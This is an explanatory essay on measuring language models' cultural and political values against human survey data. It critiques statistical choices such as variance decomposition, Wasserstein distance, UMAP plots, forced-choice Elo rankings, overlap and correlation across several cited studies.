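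The researchers tested whether a preference for middle answers could explain their results by inventing a model that always answers at the exact midpoint. They used it to check the differences between groups of people and concluded that this preference doesn't explain the main patterns. Comparing the real models' overall scores with the midpoint model's would show how much of the gap between models comes from hedging.

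A model's score should also be compared with the score two people would get with each other. On the homosexuality question, two Americans drawn at random would score only 0.62, while a model answering 10 would score 0.65 with Americans. So a model can be beyond every country's average and still agree with Americans more, on average, than they agree with each other. Without the same calculation for all 45 European questions, we can't tell from a score of 0.58 or 0.75 whether a model is outside the human range.

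Wightman and colleagues write that a particular score "does not carry much meaning", because it changes when they resample the models' answers. DeepSeek V4's score, for example, could lie between 0.59 and 0.65. But this noise is too small to explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.7, whose interval starts at 0.74, and GPT-5.5, whose interval ends at 0.59.

The study also differs from Pourdavood's on the Claude family. He found Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 nearly identical and often at the ends of the scales. Wightman and colleagues found that the Claude models' answers were not particularly consistent with one another, and at least one model leaned towards the middle. The studies used different versions of Claude and different questions. Pourdavood also picked items on which countries differ widely, many of them about sexual morality and tolerance.

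### How much do country and social position explain?

The country a person lives in explains 15% to 22% of the variation in people's alignment scores for most models, and 7% to 28% across all ten. This is at least as much as 15 other characteristics explain together, including education, income, occupation, religion and age. Country and these characteristics together explain 28% to 43%, so more than half of the variation is among people of the same country and similar social position.

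If country explains 20% of the variation, the standard deviation within countries is twice the standard deviation between them (the square root of 80/20). Sweden had the highest average alignment with the models and Bulgaria the lowest, a gap of 0.09. The gap was about 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and about 0.04 between people who live comfortably on their income and those who find it hardest to manage. More educated and less religious people also tended to be closer to the models.

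Countries could differ simply because some have more graduates or more religious people. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting each country's respondents to give all countries roughly the same social makeup. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.025 to 0.024.

Country mattered less on the 21 questions about personal values. Each question describes an imaginary person, such as one who wants to be rich or follows traditions, and asks how similar the respondent is. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, social characteristics explained considerably more than country did. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country still explained far more.

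### Are countries the right unit?

Cross-cultural researchers disagreed about using national averages before anyone surveyed a language model. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, argued that values vary much more within countries than between them. The largest of their three datasets, the World Values Survey, covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. Countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most, and values such as autonomy ranked high nearly everywhere. Only values about conformity showed the pattern they would expect if culture consisted of shared values. They concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

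Akaliyski, Welzel (one of the cultural map's two creators) and colleagues defended nations as cultural units in *On "Nationology"* (2021). They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are not evidence against national cultures. Averaging over many people, they say, removes random noise and personal quirks, leaving a country's central tendency. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls individuals toward that tendency without making them all alike.

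Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose that differences between countries account for a tenth of the variation in individual answers. A person's country then predicts little about their views. But averaging over 1,000 people per country divides the variation within a country by 1,000, so about 99% of the variation between the averages reflects real differences between countries, assuming the questions mean the same thing everywhere. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats comparing societies and studying how culture shapes individual minds as two research traditions with different principles and goals.

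The defense of national averages doesn't justify comparing them with a single model's answer. Averaging the answers of 1,000 Dutch people cancels some error, but it also merges the views of people who sincerely disagree, and a single model's answer involves no such merging.

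## Are models less varied than people?

Several studies have found that a model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of a human sample. But repeated answers measure only within-model spread. The claim that models are less varied than people can also refer to between-model spread, or to a mixture of the two.

### Two ways to get the same spread

Suppose five models each answer a question on a ten-point scale five times. In one case, each model gives the same answer every time, and the five models' answers are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In the other case, every model gives each of these five answers once. Both cases produce the same 25 answers, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 8.

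The variance of the pooled answers is the average variance within the models plus the variance of the models' averages:

| | Within models | Between models' averages | All 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model always repeats itself | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Each model gives all five answers | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If 25 people also split evenly over the five answers, a pooled comparison would show the models to be exactly as varied as the people in both cases, even though the models have nothing in common in the first case and are interchangeable in the second. People using different models would get different answers in both cases, but a user would get something new by changing models only in the first.

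The between-model spread corresponds to how much people differ from one another. The within-model spread would correspond to how much one person's answers vary when they are asked the same question on many occasions. The World Values Survey can't measure this because each respondent answers only once.

### 106 models in a space of ten values

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents from the survey's seventh wave. They concluded that advanced models "converge on a highly concentrated, idealized value core" instead of reflecting human diversity.

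The researchers gave each person ten scores, one for each basic value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The values include power, tradition, stimulation (excitement and novelty) and universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and for nature). Five language models voted on which of the ten values each survey question expresses. All five agreed, for example, that a question about the importance of friends expresses both stimulation and conformity, which a human coder might dispute. Four of the five also appear in the study's main table, so the models' shared habits may have shaped the scale.

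A person's score on a value is the average of their answers to the questions about that value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each person is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and each country is a cloud of points. The models answered 242 questions in 625 imagined situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and rank in a hierarchy. Each model has one point per situation, so it is also a cloud of points.

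To compare clouds, Zhang and colleagues used the 2-Wasserstein distance. Imagine one cloud as a heap of sand that someone has to move until it has the position and shape of the other. Moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels, and the 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average cost under the cheapest plan. For bell-shaped clouds, the squared distance splits into a part due to the averages and a part due to size and shape. With a single score instead of ten, the formula is:

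W₂² = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

If a model averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a country averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the squared distance between them is 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. About 94% of that comes from the difference between the averages.

The largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. About 91.9% of the squared gap between models and people came from differences in their averages, and only about 8% came from differences in the size and shape of their clouds. The large distances are therefore evidence that models have different average values from people, but they provide almost no evidence about whether models are less varied.

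Some of the shift may come from the scoring. As written, Zhang and colleagues' formulas average people's answers but add models' answers with plus or minus signs. They must have rescaled the models' totals, because the distances would otherwise be far larger. But if the signs still differ between people's and models' scores, that would shift all the models away from the people together.

Zhang and colleagues count 11 of 21 models for which the sum of the variances of the ten scores was lower than in any national group, although the table lists 22 models. That is only about half, yet they describe models in general as more ordered than any human population.

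Even for those 11, the comparison is between one model in 625 situations and thousands of different people. A closer human counterpart would be one person who imagines being in each of the 625 situations. The formula for models also averages over the probabilities of all possible answers in each situation. This removes the random variation between repeats, while each person's scores come from answers given once.

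### Do the models share one core?

Each model's cloud can be small even if the clouds are far apart, like the five models in the example that always repeat themselves. A shared core requires the models' average positions to be close together. Zhang and colleagues' table gives each model's distance from the average person, measured in a straight line. These are the twelve models they class as closed-source:

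| Model | Distance from the average person | Strongest value |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | universalism |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | achievement |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | stimulation |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | stimulation |
| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | stimulation |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | stimulation |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | stimulation |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | stimulation |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.066 | stimulation |
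| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.079 | stimulation |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.138 | stimulation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | universalism |

All the distances are measured from the same point, so two models must be at least as far apart as the difference between their distances (the triangle inequality). For example, a town 10 kilometers from a city and another 30 kilometers from it are at least 20 kilometers apart. Doubao 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore at least 1.505 − 0.536 = 0.969 apart.

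That is twice the largest distance between countries. The comparison doesn't exaggerate the gap, because the 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds is never smaller than the distance between their averages. The averages of any two countries are therefore at most 0.484 apart. The two models also differ more than two typical people do, since Zhang and colleagues give 0.527 as the average distance between people. (If they scored models on a wider scale than people, both comparisons would overstate the gap.)

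The other models may still form a group. Eight of the twelve are between 0.92 and 1.14 units from the average person, and stimulation is the strongest value for each of the eight. But six of them come from OpenAI, so the group partly consists of one company's products. Similar distances from the average person also don't prove that the models are close to each other, since two models that are each 1 unit away could be up to 2 units apart. Each model's ten average scores would show whether they are close, because the distance between every pair can be calculated from them.

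Zhang and colleagues contrast a stable core of large closed models with smaller open models that vary more. The models' distances from the average person don't fit this contrast. The ten open models in the table range from 0.410 to 1.146, a spread of 0.736, while the closed models have a spread of 0.969. The title of one of the paper's sections, "Different LLMs Hold Different Values", describes these figures better than the idea of a stable core does.

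### What a UMAP picture can't show

The models look much more alike in the paper's main figure, where they form tight clusters at the edge of a large human cloud. Zhang and colleagues drew the figure with UMAP, a method for showing many-dimensional data in two dimensions. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors, then places linked points close together and others apart. This preserves which points are near each other better than it preserves the distances between them.

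*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the positions and sizes of clusters in such pictures need not match those in the original data. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for umap-learn, the UMAP software, are more optimistic and list meaningful distances between clusters as one of the method's goals. But the computational biologist Lior Pachter, quoted in Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), tested the method with Tara Chari and found that it distorts both distances and larger-scale structure.

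The distortion can make clusters look more distinct than they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compared UMAP plots of real cell data and of artificial data in which all the points were almost equally far from one another. The two plots looked much the same, although the artificial data had almost no clusters.

UMAP can also hide differences. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) applied it to two clusters and a few isolated points, and UMAP placed the isolated points inside the clusters. This happened even though the original data had only two dimensions and didn't need to be compressed. UMAP could likewise place a model with unusual values among the others.

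The risk is greater when the points come from outside the data used to build the picture. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from human respondents and then added the models. *MEDAL* (2026) points out, using tests with cells from two macaques, that UMAP gives new points coordinates without indicating whether the original data support them. Models that differ from people in different ways might have the same few people as nearest neighbors, and so would land together at the edge of the picture.

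The paper's own figures suggest that distances in the picture are unreliable. It reports how far five OpenAI models are from the human center, both in the picture and in the ten-dimensional space. GPT-4o is the furthest of the five in the picture, at 5.3 units, and the nearest in the ten-dimensional space, at 0.95. Zhang and colleagues also used the picture to measure the size of each model's cloud when they compared closed and open models. The count of 11 out of 21 doesn't have this problem, because it uses all ten dimensions.

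### How many answers does a model use?

Variance depends on how far apart answers are, but a researcher can instead count how many different answers respondents give. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) counted the different answers to a survey on how strongly people express emotions such as pride, guilt and friendliness in four everyday situations. The 598 human participants were European Americans in the United States and Latin Americans in Mexico and Chile. Six models, each from a different developer, answered as a person from each country, 190 times per question.

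The ratings ran from 1 to 6. The effective number of categories is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers at each point of the scale. It is 6 if respondents use all six points equally and 1 if they always choose the same point. If 90% choose one point and 10% another, it is about 1.4, because the rare answer counts for little.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.79 | 4.94 |
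| Mexico | 3.30 | 5.26 |
| Chile | 3.23 | 5.26 |

The models used far fewer points than people did on average, although Phi 4 and Qwen 3 gave answers about friendly feelings that were at least as varied as people's when they answered as Latin Americans. This measure ignores the order of the scale, so a group split evenly between 1 and 6 scores 2, the same as a group split evenly between 3 and 4.

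These figures also compare one model's repeated answers with answers from different people. A model asked 190 times to answer as "a Mexican" gets the same description each time, while the Mexican participants differ in age, temperament and experience. The result is a good reason not to replace a human sample with repeated answers to one prompt, but the models could still differ greatly from one another.

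Abels and colleagues gave models descriptions based on the values of real survey respondents. The models' answers varied more than when the prompt gave only a country, but still much less than people's. The researchers then widened the spread by flattening the probabilities of the answers. This also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, so they added a second adjustment to restore the original average. A model can have the right average but the wrong spread, or the reverse, so a study has to check both.

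Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised the temperature, but the variety of most models' answers did not change significantly. Qwen 3's answers did become more varied, but they then matched fewer of the human study's findings.

The ratings of two different models correlated at 0.72 on average, and a model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47. This is better evidence that the models are alike, because it compares different models rather than repeats of the same one. But a correlation of 0.72 means one model's ratings account for only about half of the variation in another's. The figure would also be easier to interpret beside the correlation between two groups of people, such as the Mexican and Chilean participants.

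### Do panels of models agree more than people?

Cultural consensus theory is a method from anthropology for measuring agreement within a group when the right answers aren't known. It assumes that people who share a culture draw on the same unwritten set of answers, so the better they know it, the more similar their own answers are. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the method to 146 questions from the World Values Survey in ten countries.

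The method correlates every respondent's answers with every other respondent's. It then finds the single pattern that best accounts for these correlations and calculates the share of the variation that the pattern explains. If every pair among N respondents correlates at r, that share is r + (1 − r)/N, so in a large group it is close to the average correlation. The method gives more weight to respondents whose answers fit the pattern better when it estimates the group's shared answers.

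Pothugunta and Lalor formed a panel of 60 respondents for each country by giving ten models six prompts each, most of which asked how someone from that country would answer. They calculated the explained share separately for the panel and for the country's people, then subtracted the human share from the panel's. A positive difference means the panel agreed more than the people did.

They reported averages for two groups of five countries. In the ethnically more diverse group, which includes the United States and Malaysia, the models agreed more than people in 10 of 12 subject areas. In the less diverse group, which includes Japan and Germany, the models agreed more in 8 of 12. The differences were largest for corruption in the more diverse group (0.23) and for religion in the less diverse group (0.18).

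On ethical values and on happiness and well-being, the models agreed less than people in both groups did. The gap for well-being in the less diverse countries was the largest in the study (−0.31). The sample questions for that subject ask whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, so people's agreement may reflect similar living conditions more than similar values.

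Each model appears in the panel six times, so the panel mixes the spread within models with the spread between them. If different models' answers correlated at 0.40 and each model's own six sets of answers were identical, the explained share would be 0.46. With sixty separate models correlated at 0.40, it would be 0.41. This 0.05 gap is larger than 4 of the 18 positive differences, so those four might disappear if each model appeared only once, but it is too small to account for the largest differences.

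A more serious difficulty is that the people answered for themselves, while the models mostly had to say how someone from the country would answer. People asked to guess their compatriots' typical answer would probably also agree with each other more than people giving their own views.

The models can agree with each other and still be wrong about a country. On science and technology, they agreed with each other more than people did in both groups of countries, but their shared answer matched the people's on only 36% of questions in the diverse countries and 48% in the others. On corruption, it matched on 80% and 88%.

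### Underestimating how much societies differ

A model can also make people look too similar. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios. Each scenario combines a behavior, such as flirting, talking or reading a newspaper, with a situation. They compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people, most of them students.

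For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. The mean ratio was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.43 for GPT-5.4, and 0.47 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, all four models therefore estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Asking in local languages reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

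This finding is about each model's estimates of people's views, and models can still differ greatly from one another. Suppose that three societies rate a behavior at −1, 0 and 1. One model estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5, while another estimates 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Both halve the differences between the societies, but they differ on which society is the most permissive. Conversely, two identical models could both estimate the differences correctly.

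Small differences between estimates can be sensible when a model has little information. To minimize squared error, estimates that correlate with the truth at 0.3 should vary only 0.3 times as much as the truth. Averaged across scenarios, the four models' estimates correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33. By that standard, the estimates varied more than their accuracy justified, even though they didn't vary enough to reproduce the real differences.

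Eriksson and colleagues did find one clear similarity between the models. All four were better at judging which societies accept kissing and flirting than at judging which accept talking or reading a newspaper. When the researchers ranked the 15 behaviors by how well each model judged them, the rankings for any two models correlated at 0.79 to 0.90. Someone who checks one model's estimate of a norm against another's may therefore find that both are weak on the same behaviors.

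## How do the choice of questions, axes and statistics change the picture?

The cultural map can reveal a disagreement between models only if one of its ten questions covers it. The Economist, in an extract on Why Evolution Is True, described the questions as "especially good at distinguishing people from each other". Researchers chose them for that purpose long before anyone surveyed a language model, and questions that separate countries well may be poor at separating models.

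Suppose that on a question about religion, the standard deviation is 2 points for country averages and 1 point for models' answers. On a question about economics, it is 1 point for the countries and 2 for the models. A researcher who asks only about religion will find the models half as spread out as the countries. One who asks only about economics will find them twice as spread out, and one who asks both questions will find the two groups equally spread out.

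### Questions that divide models

The Economist also asked Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek about contested political issues. Why Evolution Is True reports that all four models agreed on same-sex marriage but differed widely on Taiwan's independence, which DeepSeek firmly rejected. They also split on whether very rich people usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed, on the grounds that the top 0.1% create outsized value for others. ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partially disagreed, citing connections, inheritance and luck, and DeepSeek disagreed outright. Asked whether children should learn that gender identity can differ from biological sex, ChatGPT generally agreed, Grok objected, and Claude gave the arguments on both sides without choosing one.

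The map has an item on homosexuality but none on Taiwan or on whether the rich deserve their wealth. Countries' answers to the homosexuality item cover most of the scale, but it probably does little to separate these four models. Nguyen and Ahmad found that other models do differ on it.

Changing the questionnaire can also change which model looks unusual. On the cultural map, Grok is the outlier, with more traditional values than the other models. The Economist also placed models on an economic and a social axis, using questions from a regular poll of American voters. On those axes, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model, while the Grok models were as socially liberal as the others and closer to the center on economics. The two results are compatible, because the map's vertical axis includes questions about God and national pride, while the American poll covers policies such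 as affirmative action.

The effect of a model's national origin may also depend on the subject. Haslett and colleagues found that origin had almost no effect on answers to general moral questions, whereas DeepSeek's answer on Taiwan matches its government's position. But one model can't represent all Chinese models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favorably or sided with its authority. Some Chinese models criticized the government freely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and listed the main areas where violations are documented.

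The same short questionnaire can make models look similar or different, depending on which questions a summary covers. In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models about AI strategy and the long-term future. The models gave surprisingly similar answers to many questions and largely agreed on which causes deserve priority. They disagreed more sharply about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Gundlach calls the evaluation, which took about two weeks, exploratory.

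Khan and colleagues tested whether a few of six cultural dimensions would group countries the same way as all six, and found that it depended on which ones they used. In the human data, including indulgence improved the match most and masculinity reduced it most. When models answered as people from those countries, uncertainty avoidance improved the match most and long-term orientation reduced it most. So a short questionnaire may summarize models' answers poorly even if it summarizes human answers well.

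A researcher could instead look for questions that separate models. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) found that different models got almost the same value scores on a fixed test, but showed much clearer differences on items that it revises as the models develop. Such items help someone choose between models, but they don't show how much the models differ in general, because they are designed to bring out disagreement. If the researcher uses the same answers to pick items and to measure differences, the selection will also favor items on which noise widened the gap between models. Collecting new answers to the chosen items would show how much of the gap remains.

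Questions from the World Values Survey don't always make models look alike. *AI Bias* compared GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama on items from the survey and found meaningful differences in both their typical answers and their full distributions of answers.

### What the answer options can record

On the map's two-option trust question, two models can look identical at temperature zero even if one gives "most people can be trusted" a probability of 55% and the other 95%. Two models at 49% and 51% are much closer, but they choose opposite answers. Opposite answers put models 1.2 map units apart in the earlier worked example.

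When several models answer 10 on homosexuality, the scale may be too short to show differences between them (a ceiling effect). A harder question, such as whether the law should require churches to marry same-sex couples, might separate them. But the answers would also depend on the models' views on religious freedom, so differences in the answers would be harder to interpret.

Ceilings also make models look more stable than they are. If a model leans strongly enough towards the top answer, rewording the question can weaken that lean without changing the recorded 10. Its noise-to-signal ratio is then zero, partly because the scale cannot record the variation.

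Giving models more answer options can spread their answers out. When Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters, the ratings were fairly concentrated with a four-point scale and more dispersed or extreme with a six-point one.

### Forced choices between pairs

Asking a model to choose between two things avoids the ceiling, because the model can't give both the top score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses this method to show how Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 rank prominent people, companies and countries. For each pair of countries, the model chooses the one whose growing influence it would welcome more, and the one it trusts more to be a force for good. In other questions, it chooses which of two people it cares about more, or which of two companies it would rather work for.

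The model gives a brief reason and then picks one of the two. Each pair appears twice, in opposite orders, so that a habit of picking the first option cancels out. The dashboard drops refusals and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining choices. This gives each person, company or country a strength s, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The strengths are then converted to the Elo scale used in chess:

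Elo = 1500 + 400 × s / ln 10

On this scale, a 100-point gap means the model chooses the higher-ranked option about 64% of the time, and a 400-point gap means about 91%.

These scores measure how consistently a model prefers one option, not how strongly. Suppose one model would rate three countries 8.2, 8.1 and 8.0 for trustworthiness, and another would rate them 9, 5 and 1. If both always pick the higher-rated country, their choices will be identical. The best-fitting gaps between scores will then be infinite for both models, because the formula gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the gap is infinite. The scores stay finite only if the choices are inconsistent or the fit is adjusted.

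Forced choices also discard the overall level of a model's ratings. A model that gives every country a low trust rating can produce the same ranking as one that gives every country a high rating.

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". This could be true even if every model ranked the people, companies and countries in the same order, since the differences might be only between those being ranked. The share of pairs on which two models make opposite choices is a more direct measure of how alike they are. The dashboard publishes the outcome of every pair, so anyone can calculate this share.

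Many forced-choice questions make a model choose when it would otherwise stay neutral. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For a model at 100%, a forced ranking would consist entirely of choices it would not otherwise have made.

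Neutral answers are informative too, because forcing a choice hides the difference between a model that picks an option in half of the comparisons and one that always stays neutral. But a weak preference can still matter, for example when a user insists on a single recommendation.

Comparing things side by side can have a similar but milder effect. In Khan and colleagues' test, models either rated their preference between two cover letters or rated each letter separately. The separate ratings generally clustered more closely around neutral than the comparative ones. The difference was statistically significant for three of the six cultural dimensions, but the largest effect was only 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1.

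### The same positions on different axes

The table below shows six of Nguyen and Ahmad's models with neighboring positions on the self-expression axis in four ways. The first two each use a chart with its left edge at 0% and its right edge at 100%. The countries' chart runs from −3.5 to 4.5 map units, which should include nearly all countries if their standard deviation is 1.81 units, as assumed earlier. The models' chart runs only from the lowest of the six models to the highest.

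| Model | Map position | On the countries' chart | On the models' chart | Country standard deviations from the average country | Model standard deviations from the six-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 78% | 0% | 1.29 | −1.52 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | 81% | 30% | 1.45 | −0.76 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 85% | 60% | 1.60 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | 86% | 70% | 1.66 | 0.26 |
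| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 90% | 100% | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | 90% | 100% | 1.81 | 1.01 |

The six models span about 12% of the width of the countries' chart and the full width of their own. The gap between the lowest and highest models is 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation is calculated across countries, and 2.5 if it is calculated across models.

The last column can't show whether the models are close together, because dividing by a group's own standard deviation always gives the group a standard deviation of 1. If the six models were a hundred times closer to one another, the numbers in that column would be the same. A chart that standardizes models and countries separately therefore always makes the two groups look equally spread out.

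The choice of models matters as much as the choice of axis. All ten models with a position on the map are between 0.3 and 3.1 country standard deviations above the average country. GPT-4o-mini would be beyond the right edge of the countries' chart.

Some of the differences in the six models' own chart may also be noise. Its whole axis is only 0.94 units long, and a change of tone moved Mistral-7B more than twice that far.

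*To Cut or Not* (2024) reports that experiments have found that truncating a chart's vertical axis changes how large and important people judge an effect to be, even when the chart marks the break. Starting the axis at zero, the usual remedy, doesn't help on the cultural map, because zero there is close to the average respondent and doesn't mean an absence of values. Including two familiar countries on the same chart would give readers a better sense of distance, and error bars would show which gaps could be noise.

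### Showing the overlap

A chart of averages doesn't show how much two groups have in common. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared groups of people that differed in gender, age, education, income, country or religion. It used data from 86,272 people on 22 variables, including values, moral attitudes and trust. The average similarity between two groups was above 90%.

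Similarity here is the share of answers that two groups have in common. In an example from Science Trends' *People from different countries, age groups and with different formal education level*, about 86% of British participants' responses had a counterpart among Polish participants' responses. Similarity was lowest between countries, which suggests that comparing country averages is one of the better ways to find differences between groups.

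If both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A gap of half a standard deviation leaves an overlap of 80%. Wolf and Hanel (2024), in *Correcting Misperceptions of Fundamental Differences Between U.S. Republicans and Democrats*, point out that social scientists consider a gap of this size sizable. In data from more than 2,000 American voters, they found that the two parties' values had a median overlap of 90.9%.

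Greg Maio, who co-wrote the 2018 study, argues in the University of Bath's *More unites us than divides us say researchers* that stressing small differences over much larger similarities leads people to misinterpret findings. But a high overlap can make a difference look less important than it is. Republicans and Democrats, for example, share most of their values by this measure and still vote for different parties.

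The overlap measure suits models only if their answers vary. A model that always answers 10 has zero overlap with one that always answers 9, the same as with one that always answers 1.

Overlap between models means more when it is measured across many conversations, because each model's behavior varies between them. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) examined 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labeled which of 339 values its replies expressed in each conversation, and the researchers reduced the labels to four axes. On the axis from depth to brevity, Opus 4.7 was 0.23 standard deviations towards depth and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards brevity. If each model's conversations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1, the gap of 0.37 between the two models leaves an overlap of about 85%.

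Anthropic calls such differences "small relative to the variation across conversations but structured and detectable". They are detectable because each model has about 103,000 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 0.004 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.37 standard deviations is more than eighty times the standard error. A user could learn little from one conversation about which of the two models wrote the replies, even though the models' averages almost certainly differ.

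These positions are relative to the average of the three Claude models. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution by 0.24, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 lean towards deference by 0.14 and 0.09. The leans almost cancel out because each model supplied a third of the conversations. The chart would look the same even if all three models were very cautious compared with people or with other companies' models.

### Two models at one point on the map

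Anthropic's four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expresses, and the cultural map's two axes also leave out most of the variation in people's answers. In an extreme case, two models can share a position on the map and disagree on every item:

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | very happy | quite happy |
| Trust | most people can be trusted | you need to be very careful |
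| Signing a petition | have done | might do |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) | 10 (always) |
| Post-materialism | 2 (mixed) | 3 (post-materialist) |
| Importance of God | 1 (not at all) | 10 (very) |
| Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) | 10 (always) |
| National pride | not very proud | very proud |
| More respect for authority | good thing | bad thing |
| Autonomy | 0 | −1 (independence only) |
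| Position on the map | (2.85, 1.20) | (2.88, 1.21) |

The positions come from the loadings, averages and standard deviations in the earlier worked example, again without each item's small weight on the other axis. The two models are 0.03 units apart, although their answers are at opposite ends of three ten-point scales.

Models A and B end up close together because their differences cancel out. On the self-expression axis, model A gains 2.54 points from trust, happiness and petitions, and model B gains 2.57 from homosexuality and post-materialism, both before the final scaling. On the vertical axis, A's indifference to God offsets its opposition to abortion.

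Across the ten standardized answers, the models differ by a typical (root mean square) 2.2 standard deviations per item, compared with 1.4 for two survey respondents drawn at random. Two models at practically the same point on the map can therefore give answers that differ much more than those of two random respondents.

Few people would answer as model A does. The axes exist because people's answers tend to be correlated. For example, people who consider God unimportant are usually more accepting of abortion. How often real models share a position while disagreeing this much depends on whether their answers are correlated in the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad's coordinates can't show this, but the answers used to calculate them could.

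*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) weights the components of each axis equally so that the same simple calculation applies to survey respondents and to models. Weighting the ten items equally instead would move models A and B slightly apart, but other pairs of models with different answers would then coincide, because any weighting still reduces ten answers to two numbers.

### Correlation and distance

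Calculating the correlation between two models' answers doesn't require the map, but it also leaves out information, because it doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. If one model answers five questions with 10, 9, 2, 8 and 1, and another with 7, 6, 3, 6 and 2, their answers correlate at 0.99 but differ by an average of 2 points.

The correlation doesn't measure differences in level or spread. The first model's answers average 6 and cover almost the whole scale, while the second's average 4.8 and stay between 2 and 7. Adding a constant to all of a model's answers, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. The second model's answers are close to 1.7 plus about half of the first's, so the correlation is almost perfect.

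Two models can also give similar answers and have a low correlation. If one answers 8, 9, 8, 9 and 8 and the other answers 9, 8, 9, 8 and 9, they differ by 1 point on every question, but their correlation is −1. The average distance between them is half that of the pair that correlates at 0.99.

The best measure depends on the question. Correlation, which Pourdavood used to compare Claude with countries, suits a study of priorities, such as whether two models rate the same actions as more justifiable than others. Distance is better for testing whether a user who switched models would get a different answer.

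Correlations between models may also be high for a reason that has little to do with models. Nearly everyone finds divorce easier to justify than stealing, so any two sets of sensible answers will rise and fall together. The example below adds a third model to the original pair, names the five questions and assumes an average answer among people:

| Is it justifiable? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of the models | Average among people |
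|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 10 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Divorce | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Bribery | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Abortion | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Stealing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The raw answers correlate at 0.99 for A and B and at 0.90 for the other two pairs. Subtracting each item's average across the models removes what the models have in common. This leaves model A with 1, 2, 0, 1 and −1, model B with −2, −1, 1, −1 and 0, and model C with 1, −1, −1, 0 and 1. A and B, which looked almost identical, now correlate at −0.62, the lowest of the three pairs, and the other two pairs correlate at −0.44.

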